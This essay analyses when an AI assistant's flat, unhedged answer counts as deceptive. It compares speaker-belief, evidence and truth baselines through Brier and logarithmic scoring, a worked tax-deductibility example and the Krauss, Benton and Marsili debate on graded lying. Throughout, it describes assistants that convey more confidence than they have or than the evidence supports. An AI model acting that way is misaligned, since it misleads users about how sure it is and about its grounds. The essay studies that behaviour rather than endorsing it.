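# When an AI's overconfident claim counts as deceptive: judging induced credence by speaker belief, evidence or truth

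## Credence, overconfident claims and the three possible baselines

An overconfident claim leaves the listener surer of something than they should be. People make such claims all the time, and so do AI assistants, which answer questions about tax, medicine or law in fluent and often unqualified sentences. Whether such a claim is also deceptive depends partly on what "should be" means. The listener may end up surer than the speaker is, surer than the evidence allows, or sure of something false, and a claim can have any one of these effects without the other two. Older definitions of deception do not account for degrees of confidence.

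### From false belief to shifted confidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. "Deceive" is a success verb on this definition, unlike "lie", so a person can lie without deceiving anyone. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his captors that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta thinks this is false, but the comrade happens to be there. On the usual definition of lying, Ibbieta lied, but he did not deceive anyone about the hiding place.

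Philosophers disagree about whether deception must be intentional. Some hold that a person who passes on a mistake in good faith has deceived the listener, while many others reserve "deceive" for intentional cases and use "mislead" for both intentional and unintentional ones. They also disagree about what the deceiver must believe. Thomas Carson's definition requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim is true. If Michael has no view about whether a bridge is safe, convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is dangerous, Michael has deceived her under this definition.

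All of these versions treat belief as something a person either has or lacks, but a weather report can make rain seem more likely without making anyone believe that it will rain. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, add the example of a poker player whose big bet does not convince an opponent that the player holds a strong hand, but creates enough doubt that the opponent folds. A definition that requires outright false belief implies that this successful bluff deceived nobody, which is hard to accept.

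The step from belief to degrees of belief is older than that paper. Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, credits Chisholm and Feehan, who observed in 1977 that the extent of a deception depends on how strongly the victim comes to believe the falsehood. Staffel (2011) and Fallis then argued for the step in a dispute with Roy Sorensen about what he called knowledge-lies. These are assertions meant to stop a listener from knowing the truth, but not to make the listener believe the falsehood. For example, a witness might contradict another witness, hoping only that the jury will no longer know whom to believe. Sorensen held that such lies involve no deception. Staffel and Fallis answered that in the interesting cases the listener becomes more confident of something false, and that this is enough for deception.

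A later paper, *Knowledge-lies re-examined*, defends Sorensen's side with a narrower account. On this account, the speaker wants the listener to stop trusting any testimony on the question, as anyone would in a room full of obvious liars. But a listener who disregards true testimony will normally become less sure of the truth, which counts as a loss on a graded view.

*Deception and the Desires That Speak against It* (Fehige and Wessels 2019) calls it uncontroversial that deception has an effect of this sort, and its list of possible effects includes weakening a true belief and strengthening a false one. "Uncontroversial" is a little strong, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view that making someone lose a true belief only keeps them in the dark, without deceiving them. Not knowing the capital of Estonia, for example, is different from thinking it is Riga. This distinction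 works well for all-or-nothing beliefs but is harder to maintain when belief comes in degrees, because if someone's confidence in a truth falls from 0.9 to 0.5, their confidence in its denial must rise from 0.1 to 0.5 if they are consistent.

### A taxpayer's question

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A listener's credence before hearing a claim is q0. The credence the claim then causes the listener to hold is q1, the induced credence.

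Suppose a taxpayer asks an AI assistant whether a certain expense is deductible. The taxpayer has no idea either way, so q0 is 0.50. The assistant replies that the expense is deductible, with no "probably" and no advice to check, and the taxpayer's credence rises to 0.95. These figures are stipulated. Assume also that tax law settles the question, so that "the expense is deductible" is either true or false. At 0.95, most people would say that the taxpayer believes it. If the reply had raised the taxpayer's credence only to 0.70, many would hesitate to call that a belief, though it might be enough for the taxpayer to put the expense on the return.

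The taxpayer's resulting credence depends partly on the reply's wording. Marsili (2014), in *Lying as a scalar phenomenon*, describes how speakers adjust the confidence they convey. A flat statement conveys plain belief, "probably" conveys less, and "certainly" conveys certainty. Tone, pauses and setting also affect this. "This meal contains no cheese" can express one degree of certainty across a restaurant table and another when a doctor says it to a patient with a deadly allergy. But the confidence a sentence expresses can differ from the confidence it induces. A taxpayer who has caught the assistant in mistakes before might hear the same flat reply and raise their credence only to 0.60.

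The credence a speaker expects to induce can differ from the one the listener forms. Krauss draws a related distinction about harm, calling the increase in inaccuracy that a listener suffers by trusting a liar "epistemic damage", and the increase the liar expects "expected epistemic damage". The actual damage can be less or more than expected. A liar who asserts a truth by mistake expects damage but does none, and a speaker who believes the listener is wholly distrustful expects none but may still do some. Krauss bases an account of lying on expected damage. In *Lying, more or less*, Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer simulate a listener exposed to repeated lies and measure actual damage, because they want to know how the lies affect the listener.

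The taxpayer's credence of 0.95 can be compared with three baselines. The speaker standard uses s, the assistant's own credence. If the assistant's credence that the expense is deductible is 0.70, it has conveyed more confidence than it has. (Language models may not have credences at all; researchers work with model confidence, a number they take from the model as an estimate.) The evidence standard uses e, the credence supported by the evidence, which here means the taxpayer's description of the expense and the relevant tax rules. The truth standard uses t, which is 1 if the expense is deductible and 0 if it is not. We write r for whichever baseline is in use.

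### Scoring a credence

Judging whether a claim helped or hurt its listener requires a measure of inaccuracy. The Brier score is the squared distance between a credence and the truth value (1 if the proposition is true, 0 if false), so lower scores are better. A credence of 0.95 scores 0.0025 if the proposition is true and 0.9025 if it is false, while a credence of 0.50 scores 0.25 either way. *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress* (Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson, 2024) sums the score over several propositions. For a yes-or-no question, including the proposition's negation would double every score without changing which is lower, so the single squared distance is enough.

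People often confuse accuracy with calibration, which is the match between the confidence someone states or holds and the share of claims that prove true at that confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives an example in which two of three propositions are true, and a person who gives all three the same credence is perfectly calibrated at 2/3. That credence has an average Brier score of about 0.22, where lower is better, and no other single credence for all three scores as well. Giving 0.95 to each scores about 0.30. Someone who could tell the true propositions from the false one would score 0.

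Calibration is thus a property of a set of claims. If an assistant's answers leave people with a credence of 0.95, and 95 in 100 of those answers are true, then these people are well calibrated overall, but five in every hundred are nearly certain of something false. The calibration figure does not show whether this taxpayer is one of the five.

### The change in expected inaccuracy

In most conversations nobody knows t for sure, so the inaccuracy has to be an expected one. Take a baseline r and treat it as the probability that the proposition is true. Judged from r, the expected Brier inaccuracy of a credence q is

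r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q²

where the left-hand term covers the case in which the proposition is true and the right-hand term the case in which it is false. Multiplying out gives

q² − 2rq + r = (q − r)² + r(1 − r).

The piece r(1 − r) stays the same whatever the listener thinks. Only the squared distance between q and r varies, and it is smallest when q equals r. Now subtract the expected inaccuracy of the old credence from that of the new one:

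(q1² − 2rq1 + r) − (q0² − 2rq0 + r) = (q1 − q0)(q1 + q0 − 2r).

A positive result means that the claim has made the listener worse off, judged from r. For the taxpayer the formula becomes

0.45 × (1.45 − 2r) = 0.6525 − 0.9r

which is positive exactly when r is below 0.725. That threshold is the midpoint between 0.50 and 0.95, as one would expect, since a baseline below the midpoint lies nearer to where the taxpayer started. When the baseline is the truth value the result is no longer an expectation but the actual change in the taxpayer's Brier score.

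The distance between credence and truth value is squared because the plain distance could never identify an overclaim about something more likely true than not. Judged from r, the expected change in the plain distance is (q1 − q0)(1 − 2r), which is negative for every increase in credence whenever r is above 0.5. Judged from a baseline of 0.6, the best credence to give the taxpayer would therefore be 1.

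The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a different objection, that the plain distance cannot support a well-known argument that credences should obey the laws of probability. The scores most commonly assumed in this literature, such as the Brier score, are strictly proper, which means that a person whose credences obey those laws expects them to score better than any others. Krauss relies on the same idea under the name "immodesty". From the speaker's point of view, a listener who moves away from the speaker's credence has become less accurate.

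### Overshooting and worsening

A baseline can serve as a test in two ways. An induced credence q1 fails the overshoot test if it is higher than the baseline r. It fails the worsening test if the formula gives a positive value.

If r is 0.9, the taxpayer's credence of 0.95 is too high, but its distance from the baseline has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.05, and the expected inaccuracy has fallen by 0.1575. Trpin and colleagues work through a similar pair of cases using only distances. A claim moves a listener from 0.5 to 0.8. If the speaker considers 0.55 the appropriate credence, the listener's distance from it grows from 0.05 to 0.25, and the speaker is to blame. If the speaker considers 0.7 appropriate, the distance shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, and Trpin and colleagues regard the claim as beneficial even though 0.8 is too high. The formula gives matching results, with expected inaccuracy rising by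 0.06 in the first case and falling by 0.03 in the second.

The worsening test compares the claim with silence, whereas the overshoot test compares it with the best thing the speaker could have said. In the example, the assistant could have said "very likely" and left the taxpayer at 0.90, so the extra 0.05 was avoidable. A taxpayer who later learns of it may reasonably resent it, even if the claim left them closer to the proper credence than silence would have.

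The worsening test also makes the verdict depend on who is listening. If r stays at 0.9 and a tax adviser who already holds 0.90 reads the same reply and moves to 0.95, the adviser is worse off by 0.0025. The novice was better off, even though the words, the final credence and the baseline were the same.

The worsening test never counts a claim as deceptive if it leaves the listener's credence unchanged, since q1 − q0 is then zero. It therefore misses cases in which a speaker keeps someone in error. Trpin and colleagues take such a case from Matthew Benton: one person is certain of a proposition, knows that another is certain of its denial, and asserts the denial. The statement is plainly a lie, but the listener was already as wrong as possible. Carson's definition of deception covers this case because it includes causing someone to persist in a false belief, and the overshoot test catches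 it too.

The two tests can disagree only when the baseline is the speaker's belief or the evidence. When the baseline is the truth and the claim raises the listener's credence, they always agree, because any increase overshoots 0 and makes the listener's credence less accurate if the proposition is false, and does neither if it is true. Claims that lower credence need no separate treatment. "The expense is definitely not deductible" lowers credence that the expense is deductible by raising credence that it is not, and the formula gives the same number for a proposition and its denial.

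A speaker applying the worsening test in advance has to guess q1, and a wrong guess can reverse the result. Suppose r is 0.70 and the assistant predicts that its reply will move the taxpayer to 0.80. If that prediction is right, the claim helps by 0.03. But the taxpayer trusts the assistant more than predicted, moves to 0.95, and ends up worse off by 0.0225, although nothing about the tax question has changed.

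The choice of score matters as well, though less often. The logarithmic score is another strictly proper measure: the inaccuracy of a credence is minus the natural logarithm of the credence given to whatever turns out to be true. It punishes near-certainty in a falsehood much more severely than the Brier score does. Judged from r, the taxpayer's expected logarithmic inaccuracy changes by

r ln(0.50/0.95) + (1 − r) ln(0.50/0.05) ≈ 2.303 − 2.944r

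and the threshold moves from 0.725 to about 0.782.

| Baseline r | Does 0.95 overshoot? | Change in expected Brier score | Change in expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | yes | +0.1125 (worse) | +0.536 (worse) |
| 0.75 | yes | −0.0225 (better) | +0.094 (worse) |
| 0.90 | yes | −0.1575 (better) | −0.347 (better) |
| 0.97 | no | −0.2205 (better) | −0.554 (better) |

At a baseline of 0.75, then, whether the assistant's reply helped the taxpayer depends on which score is used. Fallis and Lewis note that formal epistemologists have not settled which measure of inaccuracy is correct, or whether there is a single correct one, and they stay neutral because their own argument doesn't depend on the answer. The choice does matter for the taxpayer, but only when the baseline is between 0.725 and 0.782. This range widens as the claim gets stronger. If the reply had raised the taxpayer's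 credence to 0.99, the Brier threshold would be 0.745 and the logarithmic one about 0.851.

One way to choose is to ask what the credence will be used for. Levinstein, building on a theorem of Mark Schervish, scores a credence by the losses a person can expect from acting on it, averaged over the decisions that person might face. Different mixes of decisions yield different strictly proper scores. For example, one taxpayer might claim the expense at any credence above 0.60 because the penalty for a wrong claim is small, while another needs 0.90 because the penalty is heavy. The assistant's reply moves both from not claiming to claiming. Judged from a baseline of 0.75, claiming is right for the first taxpayer and wrong for the second. The Brier score gives equal weight to every such cut-off between 0 and 1, while the logarithmic score gives extra weight to cut-offs near 0 or 1, where a person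 needs to be almost certain before acting. A taxpayer who faces mostly heavy penalties therefore has some reason to prefer the stricter threshold.

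## The speaker standard: conveying more confidence than one has

The case for using the speaker's own credence as the baseline starts from blame. Deception is a wrong the speaker commits, and it seems unfair to judge speakers by anything other than what they believe. Suppose a taxi driver tells a passenger that a bridge is open, not knowing that the city has just closed it. The passenger now believes something false, but few people would call the driver a deceiver. If the driver thinks the bridge is probably closed but says it is open in order to get the fare, that is an attempt to deceive, even if the bridge turns out to be open. Both judgments depend only on what the driver believes about the bridge.

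A speaker can also apply this standard while speaking. Someone who wants to leave a listener with the most accurate credence possible has to work from their own view of the facts, so they would say the same thing whether they aimed at the truth or at matching their own credence. Aiming at what the evidence supports would usually lead them to say the same thing too, since speakers who thought the evidence supported less confidence than they had would normally become less confident. The three baselines give different results for an observer who knows something the speaker doesn't, but a defender of the speaker standard can say that the observer's extra knowledge is no ground for accusing the speaker.

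In the tax example, the assistant has a credence of 0.70 but leaves the taxpayer with a credence of 0.95. Its reply fails both the overshoot test and the worsening test, whatever the tax law turns out to be.

### Krauss's worse-off requirement

The most developed version of this view began as an account of lying. On the standard definition, a person lies only if they say something they believe to be false. Krauss thinks this requirement is a mistake, and argues against it by asking what makes liars blameworthy.

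People act on their credences to get what they want, and they tend to fail when those credences are inaccurate. A liar therefore exposes the listener to a risk, which Krauss measures by expected epistemic damage. This damage doesn't always lead to practical harm, but Krauss holds that the two are correlated.

The speaker has to use some credence to calculate the damage. Krauss argues that it must be the speaker's own, because it would be irrational to think another credence had better expected accuracy and not adopt it.

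Krauss then observes that a flat statement sounds the same however confident the speaker is. "It won't rain" is the same sentence from someone who is certain of it and someone who is guessing, so the listener's shift shouldn't depend on the speaker's credence. If the statement moves a listener from 0.50 to 0.80, the Brier formula gives an expected damage of 0.39 − 0.6s, where s is the speaker's credence in what they say. (Krauss doesn't commit to a particular score.)

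| Speaker's credence in the claim | Expected damage, listener moving from 0.50 to 0.80 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.390 |
| 0.40 | 0.150 |
| 0.49 | 0.096 |
| 0.51 | 0.084 |
| 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.80 | −0.090 |

The damage falls linearly as the speaker's confidence in the claim rises, with no jump at the point, wherever it is, where the speaker stops believing that the claim is false. Krauss's example is a speaker who is 0.6 confident that it will rain and says that it won't. That confidence may be too weak to count as belief, in which case the speaker hasn't lied under the orthodox definition. But the speaker has done the same thing as a liar to a smaller degree. Krauss compares the belief requirement to a definition of theft that covers only property worth at least $100. The police might have practical reasons for such a cut-off, but taking $40 is wrong for the same reason as taking $100.

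Another candidate for the cut-off is 0.5, so that a lie is a claim the speaker considers more likely false than true. Krauss rejects this with the case in the table's fourth row. The speaker's credence is 0.51, and the speaker knows that the listener's is 0.50, so the two are almost in agreement. The speaker then asserts the claim flatly, expecting the listener to assume far more confidence than the speaker has and to move to 0.80. The expected damage is

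(0.80 − 0.50)(0.80 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.51) = 0.30 × 0.28 = 0.084.

The speaker thinks the claim is more likely true than false but still expects it to make the listener less accurate. If accuracy is measured by the Brier score, a speaker would need a credence of at least 0.65 to make this flat statement without expecting this effect.

Krauss therefore replaces the belief requirement with the worse-off requirement, under which a statement is a lie only if the speaker expects that it would do some epistemic damage if the listener trusted the speaker at all. The trust condition allows for bald-faced lies, which speakers tell without expecting anyone to believe them. It also lets Krauss stay neutral about whether lying requires an intention to deceive.

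Krauss assumes that a listener who moves away from the speaker's credence becomes less accurate in the speaker's estimation, but this needs a qualification for expert listeners. Suppose a taxpayer describes an expense to a tax adviser, and both start with a credence of 0.50. The taxpayer expects the adviser to end up at either 0.95 or 0.05 but can't tell which. Either way, the adviser moves 0.45 away from the taxpayer. But if the taxpayer thinks that advisers are well calibrated, the taxpayer expects the adviser's Brier score to improve from 0.25 to 0.0475. Describing the expense honestly is not deceptive, and expected damage gives that result if it means expected inaccuracy and not just distance from the speaker's credence. The formula assumes that the listener will end up at the same credence whether the claim is true or false, which is reasonable for a novice who has only the speaker's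 word to go on.

### Benton's three cases

Benton (2018), in *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, objects that Krauss's account separates cases that belong together, the same fault Krauss found in the orthodox account. Benton also argues that some truth-tellers count as liars on Krauss's account.

In the first case, which the worsening test missed earlier, speaker A is certain of a proposition but asserts its denial to listener B, who is already certain of the denial. A can't expect to leave B any worse off, so this plain lie doesn't meet the worse-off requirement. The second case differs only in that B has a credence of 0.1 in the truth, which A expects the assertion to reduce slightly, so the requirement is met. Benton points out that A is equally sure in both cases that the assertion is false, and that if either is a lie, both are.

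The third case is the most important for overconfident claims. A and B both have a credence of 0.8 in a proposition, and A knows this. A asserts the proposition, expecting B to become slightly more confident. Any change counts as damage, since B already had the credence A considers most accurate. Krauss isn't committed to calling A a liar, because he never said that meeting the requirement is enough to make a statement a lie. But he did say that expected damage explains why liars are blameworthy. By that explanation, if A expects the same damage here as in the second case, A is equally blameworthy for trying to tell the truth. Benton adds that requiring an intention to deceive wouldn't fix this, since A expects B to trust A and so expects to do the damage.

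The third case is weaker than it first appears, because B's credence has to shift much further in that case to do the same damage. If B's credence in the falsehood rises from 0.90 to 0.92 in the second case, the damage A expects is 0.0364. In the third case, the same rise of 0.02, from 0.80 to 0.82, gives an expected damage of 0.0004, about a ninetieth as much. To match the second case, A would have to expect B's credence to jump from 0.80 to about 0.99. Someone who is 0.8 confident and deliberately leaves a listener almost certain looks less innocent. A person selling a house might overstate their confidence in the roof this way so that the buyer skips the survey. Benton is right that this seller isn't lying, but the buyer could fairly complain of being misled.

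### Lying and attempted deception

Marsili proposed the 0.5 cut-off that Krauss rejected. Under his "comparative insincerity condition", a speaker lies only if they are more confident that the claim is false than that it is true. As expected, the first two of Benton's three cases are lies under this condition and the third isn't.

In *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Marsili answers Krauss by distinguishing two aims that a definition of lying might have, to match what people ordinarily call a lie and to explain what is wrong with lying. Krauss gives priority to the explanation, but Marsili argues that a definition can't explain what is wrong with lying unless it also matches ordinary usage. If all lies are blameworthy in the same way, and some lies don't meet the worse-off requirement, then the requirement can't be what makes lies blameworthy. He allows that someone might construct a new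 concept for moral or legal purposes, whether or not it fits ordinary usage, but says this would be a different project from defining lying. He also thinks intuitions about borderline cases, such as the speaker at 0.51, are too weak to decide between definitions.

On his own account, lying is wrong because it breaks a norm of sincerity, and the breach is more severe the more confident the liar is that the claim is false. He thinks this account is incomplete because most lies are also attempts to deceive. He proposes that the blame for an attempt to deceive depends on expected epistemic damage, roughly as Krauss describes. On this combined view, a liar is at fault both for misrepresenting a credence and for trying to induce an inaccurate one.

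This division leaves room for overconfident claims that deceive without being lies. In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili considers a politician who is 0.75 confident that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction and says flatly that it does. He judges that the statement isn't a lie but is inaccurate and perhaps misleading, since it misrepresents the politician's confidence. He also compares what happens when the same politician says "certainly" or "perhaps". If "certainly" expresses a credence of 1 and "perhaps" a credence of 0.5, both are off by 0.25, yet people tend to find the overstatement more insincere. Marsili explains that a speaker who says "certainly" takes on a stronger commitment to the truth of the claim, whereas "perhaps" sounds prudent. This supports treating overstatement as a distinct fault, not simply as one of two ways to misreport a credence.

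Krauss later applied the idea beyond lying. *Three Essays on Applied Epistemology* (Krauss, 2019) presents epistemic damage as a way to measure the harm to anyone who is misled, with lying as the simplest case. Some objections to his account of lying lose their force against this wider use.

The table below compares the cases. The figures are credences in what the speaker asserts. The sizes of the shifts in Benton's second and third cases are stipulated here, since he says only that the shifts may be slight.

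| Case | Speaker's credence | Listener's shift | Worsening test | Overshoot test | Lie under Marsili's condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krauss's near-agnostic speaker | 0.51 | 0.50 to 0.80 | fails | fails | no |
| Benton's first case | 0 | stays at 1 | passes | fails | yes |
| Benton's second case | 0 | 0.90 to 0.92 | fails | fails | yes |
| Benton's third case | 0.80 | 0.80 to 0.82 | fails | fails | no |
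| Charitable falsehood | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.40 | passes | passes | yes |

Benton's first case is a problem for an account of deception as well as one of lying, as Marsili notes, but only if the account relies on the worsening test. Under the overshoot test, Benton's first two cases are both deceptive, so there is no need to separate them.

Benton's third case can't be avoided in this way, since the claim fails both tests. The case seems decisive against a definition of lying, but its force against an account of deception is much less clear, for the reason the house seller illustrates. It does show that the speaker standard needs some tolerance. People routinely say "the shop is open" when they are fairly sure, and listeners routinely become a little surer than the speaker. Calling all of this deception would make the word useless. Neither Krauss nor Benton says how much surer than the speaker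 a listener can become before the claim counts as deceptive.

The charitable falsehood comes from a referee whom Krauss answers in a footnote. A has a credence of 0.6 in a proposition, and B has 0.9. A knows that B's evidence will keep B from falling much below 0.6, so A says the proposition is false to bring B down to 0.6. (The table shows credences in the denial, which is what A asserts.) Judged by A's credence, B's expected inaccuracy falls by 0.09. Krauss thinks most people wouldn't call this a lie, and is willing to disagree with them if they would. The case is still partly deceptive, because B ends up with the credence that A considers right but with the wrong idea of what A thinks about the proposition. Krauss's requirement leaves out this second effect because it covers only damage to the hearer's credence in the proposition asserted.

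### Graded lies over many rounds

So far each speaker has made a single claim to a listener who trusts them. Trpin and colleagues simulated what happens when the listener hears hundreds of claims and learns how far to trust their source. In their simulation, a magician picks one of 11 coins, whose chances of landing heads run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and tosses it 500 times. The magician predicts the result before each toss. The listener sees the predictions and the tosses, and has to work out which coin it is.

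The player begins by treating all the coins as equally likely and has a trust level of 0.5, meaning neither trust nor distrust. After x predictions, of which x₁ came true, trust becomes (x₁ + 1)/(x + 2). The player takes a prediction of "heads" as evidence about the coin, with a likelihood of

trust × (chance of heads) + (1 − trust) × (chance of tails).

At a trust level of 0.5 this is the same for every coin, so the player learns nothing from the prediction. When trust is close to 0, the player reads "heads" as "tails".

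Trpin and colleagues gave the magician three styles of lying. In the simple style, the magician always names the less likely side. In the second, the magician tosses the coin in secret and announces the opposite of the result. In the third, the magician foresees the real result and announces the opposite. They ran each combination of style, coin and inclination to lie 1,000 times, for a total of 363,000 simulations, plus control runs in which the player ignored the magician. They measured the damage by the player's Brier score over all 11 coins, from 0 to 2, and by the distance between the player's expected chance of heads and the coin's true chance.

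The magician's lies did the most damage when the coin landed on one side about 70% or 80% of the time. If the coin always lands heads and the magician always says "tails", the player soon learns to believe the opposite. If the coin is nearly fair, the predictions are right about half the time, and the player learns to ignore them. The result held when Trpin and colleagues made the player trust the magician by default for the first 10, 25 or 50 rounds, but it weakened when the magician lied less consistently.

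The more relevant finding for overconfident claims is that honest predictions did almost as much damage as dishonest ones. Take a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A magician who always says "tails" is right in about 30% of rounds, so the player's trust settles near 0.3. If the magician always says "heads", trust settles near 0.7. The formula gives "tails" at a trust level of 0.3 and "heads" at 0.7 the same likelihood for every coin, so the player draws the same conclusions from both. Trpin and colleagues conclude that, within their model, people should assert outright only what they are highly confident of. They describe a speaker like the honest magician as misleading if the speaker intends to deceive, and otherwise as "partial truth-telling", but not as a liar.

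Part of this damage comes from the way the player counts evidence. In the simple style the magician says the same thing in every round, so the predictions contain nothing new after the first few rounds. The player still treats each one as fresh evidence, whereas a more sensible player would discount the repetition. With the 70% coin and trust settled at 0.3 or 0.7, repeating the calculation over 500 rounds makes the player nearly certain that the coin lands heads 80% of the time. In the other two styles the predictions vary from round to round, and the player always reached a credence of at least 0.5 in the right coin. Under simple lying, the player never reached 0.5 in 19% of simulations.

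The simulated player also sees every prediction checked immediately, while a taxpayer might wait years for an audit or never find out. Trpin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They expect that a wary listener would ignore an unchecked source for longer, but that a listener who already trusted the source would stay misled until the errors came to light. The simulations therefore give Krauss limited support. They suggest that a flat claim needn't be any less harmful when the speaker thinks it's probably true than when the speaker thinks it's probably false.

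### Sincere overconfidence

The main objection to the speaker standard is that it excuses speakers who are wrong as long as they are confident enough. Suppose two assistants read the same description of an expense and the same tax rules, which together support a credence of 0.60 that the expense is deductible. One assistant has a credence of 0.60 and the other has 0.95. Each tells a taxpayer that the expense is deductible, and in both cases the taxpayer's credence rises from 0.50 to 0.95.

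The first assistant's reply fails because, judged from 0.60, the shift in the taxpayer's credence raises expected inaccuracy by 0.1125. The second assistant's reply passes because, judged from 0.95, the same shift lowers expected inaccuracy by 0.2025 and leaves the taxpayer exactly as confident as the assistant. Under this standard, only the assistant that weighed the evidence correctly is at fault, although the taxpayer hears the same words in both cases and is equally likely to lose the deduction.

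Defenders of the speaker standard can answer that the second assistant has a different kind of fault. Its opinion is bad, but it reported that opinion faithfully. The first assistant can fix its fault by choosing different words, but asking the second to be more candid would change nothing, because it is already candid. Marsili likewise says that whether a speaker is insincere does not depend on how good the speaker's grounds are. Ordinary usage mostly fits this view. A doctor who misreads a scan and confidently gives the wrong diagnosis is incompetent, but calling the doctor a liar would be a different and more serious accusation.

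This answer covers fewer cases than it seems to, because a flat claim usually also conveys something about the speaker's grounds. In his earlier paper, Marsili imagines Pablo, who has no idea whether it is raining in Madrid and says that it definitely is. Marsili thinks this is closer to bullshit or guessing than to lying, but adds that Pablo is inviting people to trust him when he has no ground for what he says. A confident speaker can do this too. Someone who has a strong hunch that an expense is deductible, and knows it is only a hunch, may convey their real credence but also give the impression that they have looked up the rules. They don't believe they have, so on that second point the claim conveys more confidence than they have. The speaker standard catches them without a further baseline. It doesn't catch a speaker who is also mistaken about how good their grounds are.

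The speaker standard is harder to apply to manufactured confidence. A salesperson with a credence of 0.60 might avoid reading the complaints file, rehearse the pitch until it feels true, and have a credence of 0.95 by the time a customer arrives. At that moment the salesperson is sincere. A defender of the standard can instead judge the salesperson at the earlier time, when their credence was still 0.60 and they could expect the later pitch to mislead. That works for a deliberate plan, but people often talk themselves into things gradually, without foreseeing that they will mislead anyone. Training a model to be more confident raises the same difficulty, and it is more complicated because the developer, not the model, makes the change.

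The reply succeeds as a point about blame. Misreporting an opinion is different from forming a bad one, and a standard that treated them alike would lose information that matters for correcting the speaker. But a taxpayer choosing an assistant has reason to avoid both the one that overstates its confidence and the one that is sincerely overconfident. If "deceptive" is supposed to warn listeners about claims that will leave them too confident, the speaker standard misses the second assistant, which is more dangerous because it gives no sign of doubt even when asked how sure it is.

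### The underconfident speaker

Reversing the numbers produces an equally odd result. Suppose the evidence supports 0.95 but the assistant, being too cautious, has a credence of only 0.60. It says flatly that the expense is deductible, and the taxpayer moves from 0.50 to 0.95. Judged by the assistant's credence, the claim overshoots by 0.35 and causes expected damage of 0.1125, even though the taxpayer ends up with exactly the confidence the evidence supports.

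To pass the overshoot test, the assistant would have to hedge and leave the taxpayer at 0.60. The hedge would faithfully report the assistant's timid opinion, but the taxpayer's expected Brier score, judged from the evidence, would be 0.1225 worse than with the flat reply, which overclaims.

Krauss's distinction between expected and actual damage explains part of this. The assistant took a risk with the taxpayer's beliefs and was lucky, as Ibbieta's captors were when his lie about the cemetery came true. It can be at fault for the risk even though no harm followed. But if deceiving someone requires success, as the traditional definition says, we need a second baseline, either the evidence or the facts, because the speaker's credence can't settle whether the attempt succeeded. It would be strange to tell this taxpayer that they had been deceived when they hold the credence they would have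 reached by weighing the rules correctly themselves.

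## The evidence standard: conveying more confidence than the evidence supports

The evidence standard uses e, the credence the evidence supports, as its baseline, and so avoids both of these odd results. The cautious assistant's reply passes because the taxpayer ends up exactly as confident as the rules warrant. The two assistants whose evidence supported only 0.60 both fail, even though one of them was sincere.

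### What a flat answer implies

When an assistant says flatly that an expense is deductible, the taxpayer comes to believe both that it is and that the assistant has good grounds for saying so. The belief about the grounds is the taxpayer's only reason to raise their credence from 0.50 to 0.95. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) makes this point about language models using the philosopher J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts, on which to assert something is to present oneself as being in a position to assert it. If the grounds support a credence of only 0.60, the taxpayer is wrong about them, even if the assistant is sincere and the expense turns out to be deductible.

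Being wrong about the grounds for an answer can be harmful even when the answer is right. Suppose the expense is deductible, so the reply has made the taxpayer's credence more accurate. A taxpayer who thinks the assistant has checked the rules is still unlikely to pay an adviser for a second opinion, and may come back next year with a much larger question that the assistant gets wrong on equally thin grounds. A US Federal Trade Commission policy statement on advertising, FTC (1984), is based on a similar idea, that consumers would be less likely to rely on a claim if they knew the advertiser had no reasonable basis for it.

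### Whose evidence counts

"The evidence" could mean the evidence the assistant already has, what it could have found with one more search, or the evidence the taxpayer has. Suppose the assistant has the taxpayer's description and the general rule on expenses, which together support a credence of 0.80. One more search would find either an official ruling that allows this kind of expense, raising the supported credence to 0.95, or an exception that probably excludes the expense, lowering the supported credence to 0.35. The taxpayer knows no tax law but knows how often the assistant's unqualified answers to tax questions have been right. As before, the reply raises the taxpayer's credence from 0.50 to 0.95.

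| Evidence counted | Credence it supports | Does 0.95 overshoot? | Change in expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assistant has read | 0.80 | yes | −0.0675 (better) |
| The same, plus a search that finds the exception | 0.35 | yes | +0.3375 (worse) |
| The same, plus a search that finds the ruling | 0.95 | no | −0.2025 (better) |
| The taxpayer's: 95 in 100 flat answers were right | 0.95 | no | −0.2025 (better) |
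| The taxpayer's: 70 in 100 flat answers were right | 0.70 | yes | +0.0225 (worse) |

Counting only the evidence the assistant has read seems fair to the assistant, which can at least consult that evidence, but it also rewards not looking for more. By this standard, a salesperson who never opens the complaints file may have excellent evidence for the pitch.

The results of a search can't serve as a target in the same way, because nobody knows what they are until they have searched. If 0.80 is the right credence beforehand, the assistant should expect to find the ruling with a probability of 0.75 and the exception with a probability of 0.25, since 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80. What it can work out in advance is whether the search is worth making. An honest "probably" that left the taxpayer at 0.80 would have an expected Brier score of 0.16. If the assistant searched first and left the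 taxpayer at whatever credence the results supported, the expected score would fall to

0.75 × 0.0475 + 0.25 × 0.2275 = 0.0925.

Whether it should have searched then depends on how much time and money the search would take. The FTC decides how much evidence an advertiser needs based partly on the cost of obtaining it, the consequences of a false claim, and the amount that experts in the field consider reasonable. Under the Massachusetts jury instructions in *Misrepresentation* (2021), a speaker who could easily have found out the truth but didn't is reckless even if they believed what they said. By either standard, an assistant that can look up a ruling in seconds has little excuse for not doing so.

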